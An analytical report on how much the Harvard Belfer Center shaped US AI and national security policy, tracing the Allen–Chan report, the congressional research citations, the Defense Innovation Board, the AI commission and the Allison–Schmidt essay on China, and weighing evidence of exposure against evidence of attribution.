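# The Belfer Center's influence on US AI and technology policy

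## What the Belfer Center is and what would count as influence

The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs is a research center at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government and public policy. Its members work on international security and diplomacy, the environment and natural resources, and science and technology policy, and train students for careers in those fields. According to its *About Us* page, the center has more than 150 resident scholars, including Harvard professors, people with government experience, and a new group of research fellows each year.

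Since the 2010s, people at the Belfer Center have been close to US decisions on artificial intelligence and technology. Officials have read their reports, a former secretary of defense ran the center for five years, and many of its senior fellows have held high office. It is much harder to say what these ties changed, because an official can read a report and ignore it, or follow advice that many other people were also giving.

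### Origins and directors

Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, founded the center in 1973 as the Program for Science and International Affairs. Doty had worked with Soviet scientists who shared a fear of nuclear escalation. According to the Belfer Center's *Our History*, universities at the time offered no courses on arms control and international security, so the program was meant to train specialists as well as do research. The Ford Foundation, under its president McGeorge Bundy, provided early support, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's *Inside Kennedy School’s long fight*. A larger grant then moved the program from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences to the Kennedy School. The Harvard Crimson's *4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*, a 1977 news story, described the program as the first of six major research centers the school planned.

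The Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program came later, in 1990, along with a program on the environment, according to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997*. The center took its present name in 1997, after a gift from Robert and Renée Belfer.

Doty was director until 1984. Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined the term "soft power", succeeded him and served until 1990, followed by the physicist Ash Carter until 1993 and William Clark until 1994. Graham Allison, a scholar of national security and former dean of the Kennedy School, led the center for 22 years from 1995. Carter returned as director in July 2017, after serving as President Obama's secretary of defense. Eric Rosenbach, his chief of staff at the Pentagon, became co-director, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Ash Carter to head Belfer Center* (2017). Carter died in October 2022, and Rosenbach remained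 co-director until the following July. Meghan O'Sullivan, a former deputy national security adviser to President George W. Bush, became director on July 1, 2023, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Kennedy School names Meghan O’Sullivan director of Belfer Center*.

### Who pays for it

The Belfer family is the center's most important donor. It followed its gift of the 1990s with another $15 million in 2016. The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School's Belfer Center Receives $15 Million* reported that $5 million was for a project on cyber security and $10 million was for a "New Initiatives Fund" to support other new work. Robert Belfer told the newspaper that a program on China would be welcome. More gifts accompanied Carter's return in 2017, endowing his professorship in "technology and global affairs" and paying for student aid and research.

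Harvard Kennedy School listed the family among the donors of $35 million or more to its fundraising campaign, which counted gifts and pledges from July 2012 to June 2018. That figure covers the whole school and probably includes the 2016 and 2017 gifts, so adding them to it could count them twice. Belfer Center (2025) announced that Laurence Belfer, the couple's son, had become co-chair of the center's International Council, a body of advisers and supporters.

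Other donors pay for particular programs. The Charles Koch Foundation's *MIT and Harvard Kennedy School Launch Collaborative International Studies Program* (2017) reported a gift of $3.7 million for fellowships in grand strategy, which the center runs jointly with MIT. A Kuwaiti foundation gave $6 million for work on the Middle East, according to the Belfer Center's *Harvard Kennedy School Receives $6 Million Gift to Extend Opportunities*. Neither gift was for work on AI. None of these figures is an annual budget or shows what share of the center's AI research any one donor funds.

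### The programs on AI and technology

Four programs have dealt with AI or with the rivalry between the United States and China that frames much of US policy on it.

Carter set up the Technology and Public Purpose Project in 2018. According to the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose*, the project's members believed that the problems new technologies cause need both government regulation and self-governance by the industry. Much of their work was introductory, including factsheets and primers meant, in the center's words, to bring policymakers and their staff "up to speed at a conversational level", with questions for them to consider. The project was still running some months after Carter's death. More than 175 people came to its conference in May 2023, according to the center's *Summit Envisions a Future of Public Purpose-Driven Innovation* (2023). The center now describes the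 project in the past tense.

According to the Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2023*, Rosenbach launched the Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program in 2023. It covers subjects from plans for the defense of Taiwan to AI, autonomous systems and space. The program is also interested in execution, and the Belfer Center's *Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy* attributes the failure of many well-conceived strategies, particularly those on technology, to poor implementation. In 2025 the program published an index that assesses the technologies likely to shape military power.

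The Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy began in September 2024. Its director is Michael McQuade, a former research executive who had served on the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body. The program's stated concerns included the balance between security and innovation in competition with China, and the international governance of technologies that change faster than policy does (Belfer Center, 2024). The program funds fellows and research by Harvard faculty, and it planned to help graduate students move into government jobs. One of its projects, Move37, develops AI tools for negotiation and crisis management.

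Allison's Avoiding Great Power War Project focuses more on China and Russia than on technology. Its central idea is what Allison calls Thucydides's Trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. This report includes the project because Allison's work on China covers technology and the project's members deal directly with senior US national security officials.

The center's best-known work on AI is older than the three technology programs. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (the Allen–Chan report) in July 2017, the month Carter succeeded Allison. The programs therefore did not produce the report, and its reception is not evidence of how their own work was received.

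Reports from the Belfer Center carry the views of the people who wrote them. The AI factsheet in the center's *Technology Factsheet Series* (2020), for example, includes a notice that its views are "solely those of the authors" and do not imply endorsement by Harvard, the Kennedy School or the center. This is normal for a university, where professors and fellows are free to disagree with each other, but it means that the center rarely has a position on a question of AI policy. When a journalist or an official writes that Belfer recommended something, the recommendation usually came from one or two named people, some of whom were at Harvard only briefly.

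### The government bodies

Five government bodies come up again and again in the history of US policy on AI and national security:

- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies.
- The Defense Innovation Board is a Pentagon advisory board of outside experts, which Carter founded as secretary of defense in 2016 and which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was the first to chair.
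- The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary commission that Congress created in 2018 and that Schmidt chaired until it closed in 2021.
- The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the Pentagon's AI office from 2018 until 2022, when the department merged it into a larger one.
- The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes background reports for members of Congress.

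A mention of a Belfer study means something different in each of these places. A CRS analyst's job is to tell members of Congress what others have written, so a citation there is close to routine. A commission makes its own recommendations, and an office such as the JAIC had money to spend.

### Exposure, match and attribution

According to Donald Abelson, a Canadian political scientist who studies think tanks, their directors concede to scholars that influence is nearly impossible to measure but tell donors that it is enormous, citing press citations, downloads and appearances before legislative committees as proof. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, Abelson objects that such figures record how active an organization is and are little evidence of its effect. Counting outputs, such as publications and testimony, does not measure outcomes, which are the decisions policymakers make.

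The same objection applies to prizes and rankings. The center has often cited its rank as the world's top university-affiliated think tank in a University of Pennsylvania index. Abelson says many consider the index's rankings "arbitrary and impressionistic," and that top-ranked organizations use them to raise money.

Abelson's distinction still does not separate a decision that agrees with advice from one that the advice caused. Making all these distinctions requires three terms.

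*Exposure* is evidence that officials read, heard or cited a work. It is the easiest of the three to find, and researchers can now measure it on a large scale. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations among about 2 million policy documents from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organizations, covering 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited policy documents that drew on scientific research, think tanks were their most frequent source. Exposure to think tanks is therefore widespread, but the study also found that House and Senate committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. At least some citations, then, probably support a view that the committee already held. Such a citation shows that somebody knew of the report, but the committee may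 have made its decision first.

A *match* is a government decision that agrees with an earlier recommendation, whatever the reason for the decision. Matches are easy to find, because the center published more than 200 pieces of research and analysis in 2025 alone, and some of its advice will agree with almost anything the government goes on to do. Officials and scholars also respond to the same events and talk to the same people. A match is therefore better evidence of influence when the recommendation was unusual. "The Pentagon should invest more in AI" was common advice by the late 2010s, so a budget increase is weak evidence that officials listened to any particular adviser. A match on a peculiar design for a new office, or on a phrase that appears in one report and later in a directive, would be stronger evidence.

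*Attribution* is evidence that the decision would have been different without the work or the person. People normally mean this when they talk about influence, and it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Useful evidence includes a draft that changed after the people writing it read a report, or the recollection of an official who gains nothing by sharing the credit. It also helps to know whether anyone else was pressing for the same thing at the time.

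The center's proudest claim of this last kind has grown stronger over time. In the early 1990s, under Carter's first directorship, its researchers studied what would become of the Soviet nuclear arsenal as the Soviet Union collapsed. Congress then passed the Nunn–Lugar legislation, which paid to secure and dismantle those weapons. In its 1996–97 annual report, the center wrote that its work had made "a material contribution" to the law. Its current history calls the law "a direct result of our work". Unlike the earlier wording, this rules out the possibility that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar would have arrived at much the same bill without the center. The stronger claim may well be right, since Carter knew both the subject and the senators. But attributing the law to the center requires an account of what Congress would have done without its work, and the center provides none with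 either version of the claim.

One could object that this standard is too high, because research seldom works by changing a single decision. Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use social science, argued in 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", a line that *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy’s sake* treats as central to her argument. On this view, a report can matter a great deal by giving officials a way to think about AI, say as a technology comparable to nuclear weapons, even if no memo ever credits it. Missing attribution therefore doesn't prove that a work had no effect. But to show influence rather than just exposure, someone who claims that a report changed how officials saw a problem still has to show that they saw it differently before and did not get the new view elsewhere.

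### A test case: Allison's teaching cases

In its account of its 2025 activities, the Belfer Center wrote that Allison had updated two teaching cases, *Meeting the China Challenge* and *Responding to a Taiwan Quarantine*. A teaching case describes a decision for students to work through in class. According to the center, staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, and at the Defense and State Departments now use these two cases, as well as Harvard students.

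This is a self-reported claim of exposure. It is plausible because Allison has advised one secretary of defense, served as an assistant secretary under another administration, and known people in these departments for decades. But the center did not name an office, course or date, or give a number of users, so the use could have been anything from a regular training session for senior planners to a few people passing a file around. The claim also appeared in a yearly review that credits the Belfer family's gifts with making new research and senior appointments possible, and Abelson would expect a think tank to be least modest in that setting.

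There is no match, because the center pointed to no decision that agrees with anything in the cases. A match would be hard to find anyway, because the cases don't all favor a particular decision. One, on a Taiwan quarantine in which China would restrict traffic to the island without declaring war, has readers choose among responses, and a better-prepared reader may choose any of them. There is no attribution either, because the center pointed to no decision that the cases could have changed. Both cases are about China, so the claim is even further removed from AI policy.

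A syllabus from one of the departments would independently confirm the exposure. An official's account of a contingency plan that changed after a session on the Taiwan case would be some evidence that the session influenced the plan. The center offered neither, so the statement counts only as self-reported exposure.

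## What government took from the Allen–Chan report

There is more evidence of who read the Allen–Chan report than of who read Allison's teaching cases. An intelligence official asked for the report, and CRS analysts cited it in public footnotes. Those footnotes show that the analysts used other parts of the report but not its recommendations.

### How the report arose

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the study while working toward joint degrees at Harvard, which paid for the work. Their client was Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA. A short notice in Defense & Aerospace Report, *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (July 18, 2017), reported that Allen and Chan had written the study on Matheny's behalf.

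At least one senior official therefore almost certainly read the report. But an official who asks for a study of AI and national security already thinks the subject matters, so Matheny's interest is poor evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

In their acknowledgments, Allen and Chan thank Matt Daniels of the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that studies long-term military competition, for insights found throughout the study. Some of the study's ideas therefore came from the Pentagon. If a later Pentagon document matches the study, its drafters may simply have talked to the same colleagues Allen and Chan did.

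Some of the advice also suited the people who had helped with the report. Allen and Chan recommended more money for basic AI research at four agencies, including IARPA. They also wanted the Pentagon to fund long-term strategic analysis of AI, which is close to what the Office of Net Assessment does. This isn't improper, but these offices had their own reasons to want the funding and would probably have asked for it anyway.

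### The argument from four technologies

According to the Belfer Center's summary of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, machine learning could already automate much of the work of analyzing satellite images and defending computer networks. Allen and Chan based their argument on the forecast that future progress would matter at least as much to national security as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had.

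Allen and Chan considered the effects of AI in three areas. In military affairs, cheap technology such as long-range delivery drones might let weak states and armed groups carry out the kind of precision strikes that only strong states had been capable of. In intelligence, analysts would have more data than ever, but forgers could produce convincing audio and video. In the economy, a small country with a lead in AI might gain power out of proportion to its population.

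Allen and Chan then compared four earlier technologies (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech) to draw lessons for AI. They used five dimensions: destructive potential, cost, complexity, the overlap between civilian and military uses, and how hard the technology was for other countries to monitor. Nuclear weapons are very destructive, but they are expensive, difficult to build, and require large plants that satellites can see, all of which helps governments control them. AI could be destructive without any of these limits, since it may be cheap, software is easy to copy, and civilian companies do most of the research. Allen and Chan concluded that AI might be a "worst-case scenario" for the governments that have to manage it.

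They also drew up a scorecard of how well the US government had handled each of the four technologies. It used three goals: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful use, and reducing the risk of catastrophe. The same goals organize the study's 11 recommendations. Between the scorecard and the recommendations come five lessons:

- Radical changes in technology lead governments to consider radical policies. Allen and Chan thought that some governments might go as far with AI as they had in the early decades of nuclear weapons.
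- Arms races are sometimes unavoidable, but governments can manage them.
- Government has to promote commercial activity and also restrain it. The example is the Nene, a British jet engine that Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied it for the MiG-15, a fighter that flew against Western pilots in Korea.
- Government has to set formal goals for safety and pay for them. In all four cases, safety improved after the government created organizations for the purpose and gave them money, skilled people and enough authority to "win bureaucratic fights".
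- The national interest changes with the technology. The United States went from developing biological weapons to giving them up as they became cheaper and simpler to make.

The choice of cases weakens Allen and Chan's lessons. All four technologies turned out to matter a great deal, and none was a technology that experts had expected to transform war but that fell short. The cases can therefore suggest how to manage a transformative technology, but they can't show that AI is one. That claim depends on the forecast at the start of the report. In the summary, Allen and Chan write cautiously that future progress "has the potential" to be transformative, but in the first lesson they call the implications for national security revolutionary.

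### The aircraft lesson

The second lesson affected policy most directly, because it concerns what governments should not bother attempting. In 1899, governments that feared aerial bombing agreed at The Hague to ban it, but both sides bombed each other from aircraft in the First World War. Allen and Chan expected AI to be as irresistible to soldiers and spies as aircraft had been. They concluded that preventing wider military use of AI is "likely impossible", and that governments should instead aim to manage it safely and effectively.

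The history is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1899 declaration banned dropping projectiles from balloons, lasted only five years, and came before the first powered flight. Several large powers, including France and Germany, did not accept its renewal in 1907. It was closer to a short moratorium on a weapon that hardly existed than to a settled ban that states then broke. One could conclude from it that governments should not let a ban expire.

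Biological weapons, another of the study's cases, are a partial counterexample. The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international convention banned them a few years later. But the Soviet Union secretly built a huge program after signing, which supports Allen and Chan's worry about technologies that are hard to monitor.

Allen and Chan called outright bans on AI in national security unrealistic, but they recommended that the National Security Council and the State Department study which uses the United States should try to restrict by treaty. One such limit was to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

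Other analysts preferred milder comparisons. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) likened AI to computers and electricity, and found nothing inherently worrying in an army's use of any of them. On this view the danger lies in specific applications, such as lethal autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear operations. In 2018 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared the spread of AI through society to industrialization. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) left open whether AI's effects would be revolutionary or incremental.

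The choice of comparison matters because each suggests a different policy. Comparing AI with electricity, for example, does not suggest an arms control treaty. Still, the disagreement is smaller than it first seems. Allen and Chan also compared AI with computers and the industrial revolution, and the Stanley Center accepted that the combined effect of many applications could change warfare profoundly. Both ultimately favored limits on particular uses.

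The Pentagon was also already familiar with the comparison to nuclear weapons. In January 2016, 18 months before the study appeared, General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked whether commercial technology would multiply military force the way tactical nuclear weapons, or precision and stealth, once had. His question is evidence against the idea that Allen and Chan taught officials to see AI this way.

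### The footnotes in the CRS reports

Selva's remark appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), which is also the best record of how people in government used the Allen–Chan study and has the same title. Daniel Hoadley, an Air Force fellow at CRS, wrote the first edition, dated April 2018, for Congress, which was considering how much to spend on military AI and what limits to set.

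Ten of its 218 notes cite Allen and Chan, which is a lot for one study. But 12 cite Elsa Kania's CNAS report on Chinese military AI, and 11 cite a study of AI and robotics by Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses.

CNAS was much more prominent, with 33 notes citing its publications or its staff's articles, testimony and interviews. Fifteen of these cite Paul Scharre, its specialist on autonomous weapons, more than cite Allen and Chan's study. Two other notes cite a CNN opinion piece that Allen wrote in September 2017. These could be counted under either Belfer or CNAS, because Allen also had ties to CNAS, and CNAS (2018) listed the Belfer study on its website.

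What the ten notes support is more revealing than their number. Hoadley used the study for these points, among others:

- The same kind of image recognition can find cats in online videos and terrorists in drone footage.
- Google canceled government contracts at two robotics companies that it had bought.
- A thief who steals the plans for an F-35 still has to build the aircraft, but stolen software works immediately.
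- AI may weaken the link between a country's military power and the size of its population.

These are useful examples and observations. None of the ten notes supports a passage about any of the 11 recommendations.

Only one note cites a point central to the historical argument. It supports Hoadley's statement that many experts saw a "sense of inevitability" about AI and expected it to be highly influential. The phrase comes from Allen and Chan's discussion of aircraft, and the note cites no other work, so "many experts" rests on a single study. Hoadley's next sentence gives Selva's contrasting view that it might be too early to tell.

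Hoadley then sorted expert opinion into groups that expected AI to have a minimal, evolutionary or revolutionary effect on combat. Allen and Chan belong in the last group, but the passage on revolutionary effects doesn't cite them. (The "Allen" in its citation of "Allen and Husain" is John Allen, a retired general.) Allen and Chan's historical framework, the most original part of their study, is almost entirely absent from Hoadley's report. Hoadley introduced AI to readers by quoting Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, who compared it to electricity.

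Hoadley also had other sources for similar ideas. CRS interviewed Matheny, the study's client, in October 2017, and its report draws on the conversation twice, once about IARPA's research and once about the risk that China's centralized push for AI would end in a large failure.

Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, updated its report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* twice in 2019. The January edition has 241 notes, of which 11 cite the Allen–Chan report and about 34 cite CNAS work or people. The November edition also cites the Allen–Chan report 11 times, but ten of those notes carried over from 2018, so the count is weaker evidence of continuing interest than it seems. The added note is in the passage on deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio and video made with AI.

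### The recommendations and later policy

Other officials could have acted on the recommendations even if CRS analysts ignored them, so the table compares six of the 11 with what was already happening in July 2017 and what the government did afterwards. The last column lists the people or works that CRS cited on the same subject.

| Recommendation | Before July 2017 | Later action | Whom CRS cited |
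|---|---|---|---|
| Create AI safety organizations in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies | No independent body enforced AI safety standards | CRS still reported the gap in November 2019; the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 | An official at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Invest in "counter-AI", for attacking enemy AI and protecting one's own | Researchers had fooled image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture | The National Security Agency (NSA) announced an AI Security Center in 2023 | Allen and Chan, on the damage from a weakness that many systems share |
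| Have NIST and the NSA explore ways to counter AI forgery | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already had a program to detect altered images and video | DARPA's program produced its first tools for catching deepfakes in 2018 | Allen's CNN piece in 2018; the study as well from 2019 |
| Fund long-term strategic analysis, a "RAND Corporation for AI" | The Office of Net Assessment and RAND did such work on other subjects | Congress created the NSCAI in 2018 | Not Allen and Chan |
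| Study which uses of AI to restrict by treaty | UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use in 2024 | Mainly Scharre, on the UN talks |
| Increase funding for basic AI research | Pentagon spending on AI contracts was already growing | DARPA announced $2 billion for AI programs in 2018 | Congressional testimony and the Army Science Board, on funding in general |

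Of the Allen–Chan recommendations that match government action, more money for research is the weakest evidence of the report's influence, because the advice was common. The Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI contracts rose from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to more than $800 million in 2017, according to the January 2019 edition of a Congressional Research Service report. Fiscal year 2017 was three-quarters over when the Allen–Chan report appeared.

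The proposal for safety organizations is a better test of the Allen–Chan report's influence, because it was less common and came directly from one of the report's five lessons. Hoadley's April 2018 report for the Congressional Research Service describes the lack of an independent body for AI safety standards as perhaps the most immediate policy concern among analysts. But its footnote cites an October 2017 conversation with Mike Garris, a NIST official. The footnote doesn't show whether Hoadley, who knew the Allen–Chan study, asked Garris about the subject because of it or Garris raised it unprompted.

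Sayler's January 2019 update added Ash Carter's suggestion of an "AI czar" to coordinate such efforts. CRS took the suggestion from a newspaper column by David Ignatius. Carter was directing the Belfer Center at the time, though CRS identified him only as a former secretary of defense. The report put his idea for organizing AI policy before Congress but included none from the center's best-known AI study.

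The government was slow to act on safety. It created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, six years after the study and after chatbots had made AI safety a public issue. Allen and Chan had wanted dedicated organizations inside the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but the institute belonged to the Commerce Department, so it matches their recommendation loosely at best.

CRS used Allen's work most clearly on forgery. In 2018 Hoadley cited the CNN piece on the possibility that Russia was developing tools to fake audio and video, and the following January the notes on deepfakes also cited the study itself. Both citations gave exposure to a point that Allen and Chan had made early. But there is little reason to credit them with DARPA's detection program, because it was older than the study and they had recommended work by two other agencies.

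The proposal for a "RAND Corporation for AI" referred to the research organization that grew out of an Air Force project after the Second World War and whose analysts helped shape nuclear strategy. The NSCAI did some strategic analysis, but it was a temporary commission. A permanent institute funded by the Pentagon would have matched the proposal much more closely.

The agreement between Biden and Xi fits what Allen and Chan had in mind on treaties, but it is a statement by two leaders, not a treaty. The principle of human control was also already familiar. Since 2012, Pentagon policy had required commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, and diplomats had been discussing human control at the UN for three years when the study came out.

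### Allen's move into government

In 2019 Allen joined the Pentagon's JAIC, the kind of office that could have carried out some of the report's recommendations, and he later became its director of strategy and policy. The Congressional Research Service put the JAIC's budget at $1.75 billion over six years, and other parts of the Pentagon had to coordinate with it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year.

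The JAIC already existed when Allen arrived. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan had established it in June 2018, and the Defense Innovation Board had proposed a Pentagon center for AI in 2016, before the study. The JAIC's main job was to get AI into use across the department, whereas Allen and Chan had recommended a safety role.

The study may still have mattered to Allen's work there. Work for the director of IARPA is a good credential for a job in defense policy, and an official can apply ideas from a student project without citing it. Much of the credit would then belong to Allen himself and to the Pentagon officials who hired him. In 2022 Allen left for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, to lead its work on AI governance.

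## Eric Schmidt's commissions and the reports on rivalry with China

Journalists and researchers trace the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to a proposal by the Defense Innovation Board. Ash Carter, who founded the board, later ran the Belfer Center, and Eric Schmidt, its first chair, later wrote about China with Graham Allison. These ties make the board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Schmidt also chaired, natural places to look for the Belfer Center's influence, but the dates suggest that people and ideas moved from government to the Belfer Center at least as often as in the other direction.

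### The board's proposal and the JAIC

The board's 15 members came from companies and universities. At their first meeting, on October 5, 2016, they discussed 11 interim recommendations, as Pellerin reported in *Defense Innovation Board Makes Interim Recommendations* (2016). One was for a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" in the Pentagon to advance applied research on AI. Carter accepted it the same month, before the board formally voted on it, according to Ferdinando's *Advisory Board Approves 11 DoD Innovation Recommendations* (2017). The board voted on January 9, 2017, eleven days before the administration left office.

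More than a year passed before the Pentagon adopted the idea. Schmidt kept pressing for it, and told an audience at CNAS in November 2017 that the board's most important advice was for the Pentagon to catch up in AI, as Garamone reported in *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says* (2017). On April 12, 2018, Carter's successor, Jim Mattis, told a House committee that the department was considering a joint office for its AI work. Two weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still described the board's proposal as unimplemented. The order creating the JAIC came on June 27.

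A secretary of defense formally accepted the proposal, so the department's leadership clearly knew of it. The JAIC also resembled the proposal, though loosely. The board had wanted a center for applied research, and Schmidt hoped that the Pentagon would build it with one or more universities, according to Defense News. The JAIC focused on putting AI into use and left longer-term research to other parts of the department.

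Crediting the board with the JAIC is harder, because accounts of the office's origins differ. The board had "championed" the idea, according to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018), and GovAI's *JAIC*, a summary from a research group on AI governance, treats the office as the result of the board's proposal. Dana Deasy, the official responsible for the JAIC, gave Congress a different explanation that December. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2018), he cited the new National Defense Strategy, a section of that year's defense act, and the lessons of Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. He mentioned the board only for its work on ethical principles.

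Deasy had reasons to credit his own department, so his silence about the board doesn't show that it was irrelevant. But the Pentagon had other reasons to act. It counted 592 projects that involved some AI, and officials worried about China's spending, so some kind of coordinating office was likely by 2018. The board probably made that office easier to propose and may have led the Pentagon to create it sooner.

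None of this is evidence of the Belfer Center's influence, because the center gained these people after they had shaped Pentagon policy elsewhere. Carter was secretary of defense when he accepted the proposal, nine months before he returned to Harvard. Michael McQuade was an executive at United Technologies when he served on the board, years before he joined the center.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

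Congress gave the NSCAI its mandate in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, part of the yearly legislation that sets defense policy. The commission was to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security, covering subjects from research funding and the workforce to ethics and the risks of military use. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members. Mac Thornberry, a Republican who led the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people.

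NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* lists executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the commission's members. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Jason Matheny, the client for the Allen–Chan report, was also a member. According to the encyclopedia entry *Defense Innovation Board*, Schmidt remained chair of that board until September 2020, so he led both bodies for more than a year.

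The final report appeared in March 2021 and ran to 756 pages. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Their main proposals were expensive:

- a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House;
- a Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve, to bring technical workers into government;
- $40 billion for federal AI research and development;
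- perhaps $35 billion to revive chip manufacturing in the United States.

They called the research money "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

The commission delivered recommendations as it went along and included draft legislation, which congressional committees can adapt instead of writing their own. NSCAI (2020) attached legislative language to its first quarterly recommendations that March. According to Defense Daily, staff planned to spend six months after the final report working with Congress, the White House and the JAIC to get proposals adopted.

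Congress adopted some of the commission's recommendations early. A former commission spokesperson told The Batch, for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), that lawmakers had put 19 of them into the defense act for fiscal year 2021. The commission put the number at over 19, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. The act became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the commission's final report, so these recommendations came from its earlier work. The Batch also gave a figure of more than 190 laws in 2021 alone, which can't be a count of statutes because Congress passed fewer than 100 that year.

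The next year's defense act required reports on the commission's recommendations for the Pentagon, what the department was doing about them, and the funding for each activity, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. This was weaker than requiring the department to carry out the recommendations, but it did force officials to read them.

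Congress did more on chips than the commission had asked, providing $39 billion in manufacturing incentives through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Here too, there was pressure from outside the commission, since senators had introduced a chips bill in June 2020 and a chip shortage had since stopped production at car factories.

Policy can still be attributed to the NSCAI with much more confidence than to the Allen–Chan report, because Congress had asked for the commission's advice, the commission wrote it as draft legislation, and its staff followed the drafts through the committees. Comparing those drafts with the enacted text would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

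### What Belfer contributed to the commission

Christie Lawrence links the center's research directly to the NSCAI. She co-wrote *The Case for Increased Transatlantic Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* at Belfer's Cyber Project, then joined the commission's staff to work on international cooperation. She and three colleagues presented the commission's findings at a Belfer Center seminar, *The NSCAI Final Report*, whose announcement includes her biography.

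The commission had already recommended better cooperation with allies in March 2020, five months before the paper came out, so the paper probably did not prompt that recommendation. Lawrence may well have improved the details. At the seminar, commission staff explained their conclusions to an audience that Belfer had gathered, which is evidence that the commission's ideas reached Belfer's circle rather than the reverse.

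The commission's executive director, Yll Bajraktari, has a master's degree in public policy from Harvard. That credential is common in Washington and provides little information about the center's research.

When the NSCAI closed in October 2021, much of its work moved to a private organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Bajraktari continuing as head. Miller reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (2021) that the team behind the final report would continue with Schmidt's backing. Schmidt had gone from chairing a commission that answered to Congress to funding a think tank that could lobby for the same program, and neither body depended on Harvard.

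### One essay, two bylines

Allison and Schmidt's joint work is the closest connection between the center and the commission. It first appeared without Schmidt's name.

*Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest, carried only Allison's byline. Allison wrote that he had spent the past year collaborating with "a prominent leader in the technology industry", and a note at the end thanked this person, who had requested anonymity. The essay dates from late 2019, based on its mention of a speech the secretary of defense gave at an NSCAI conference that November and its references to "this year" and "last year".

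In August 2020 the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* presented almost the same text under two names. Allison and Schmidt (2020) now wrote that "we have been collaborating over the past year", so the unnamed technology leader was almost certainly Schmidt.

Schmidt chaired the NSCAI when both versions appeared. The essay says that Congress has set up a commission under Schmidt to develop a strategy for AI, and it offers five pointers "in the hope of being helpful to that effort". Readers in 2019 had no way of knowing that Schmidt had probably helped write this advice to his own commission. Both versions also quote him in the third person, as an authority on how AI might have saved the Soviet Union.

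Allison and Schmidt began the essay by claiming that China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI. They supported this with six kinds of indicator: consumer products, financial markets, research and patents, international competitions, talent, and national conditions such as law and public attitudes. For example, WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. China also graduated about three times as many computer scientists as the United States. Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would "catch up and pass us quickly", but they thought America "can and must win" the race.

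Some of these indicators measure AI poorly. For example, Americans had little need for Apple Pay because they already had credit cards. According to a more careful passage in the essay, China's data and workforce would give it the advantage if the coming decade was mostly about applying known methods, while the United States would have the advantage if progress depended on breakthroughs.

The five pointers mostly describe strengths that America already had, such as the English language and its companies' early lead. The closest to a policy is to recruit talent from around the world. The last is to cooperate with China where neither country can protect itself alone.

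### Who influenced whom

The commission's wording is close to the essay's. In March 2020, NSCAI wrote about efforts to "win the AI competition", and a year later Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win" it. They described China as a peer in many areas and a leader in some, and said it aimed to pass the United States within a decade. The executive summary of the final report uses the phrase "race for AI supremacy".

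Allison probably did not give the commission its language, although the National Interest version came before all three. According to Defense News, Schmidt was already warning by April 2018 that China would surpass the United States in AI by 2025 and calling for a "Sputnik moment". The essay's forecast gives nearly the same date. Schmidt probably brought his existing view to both projects, and Allison gave it historical comparisons and a wider audience among foreign policy experts.

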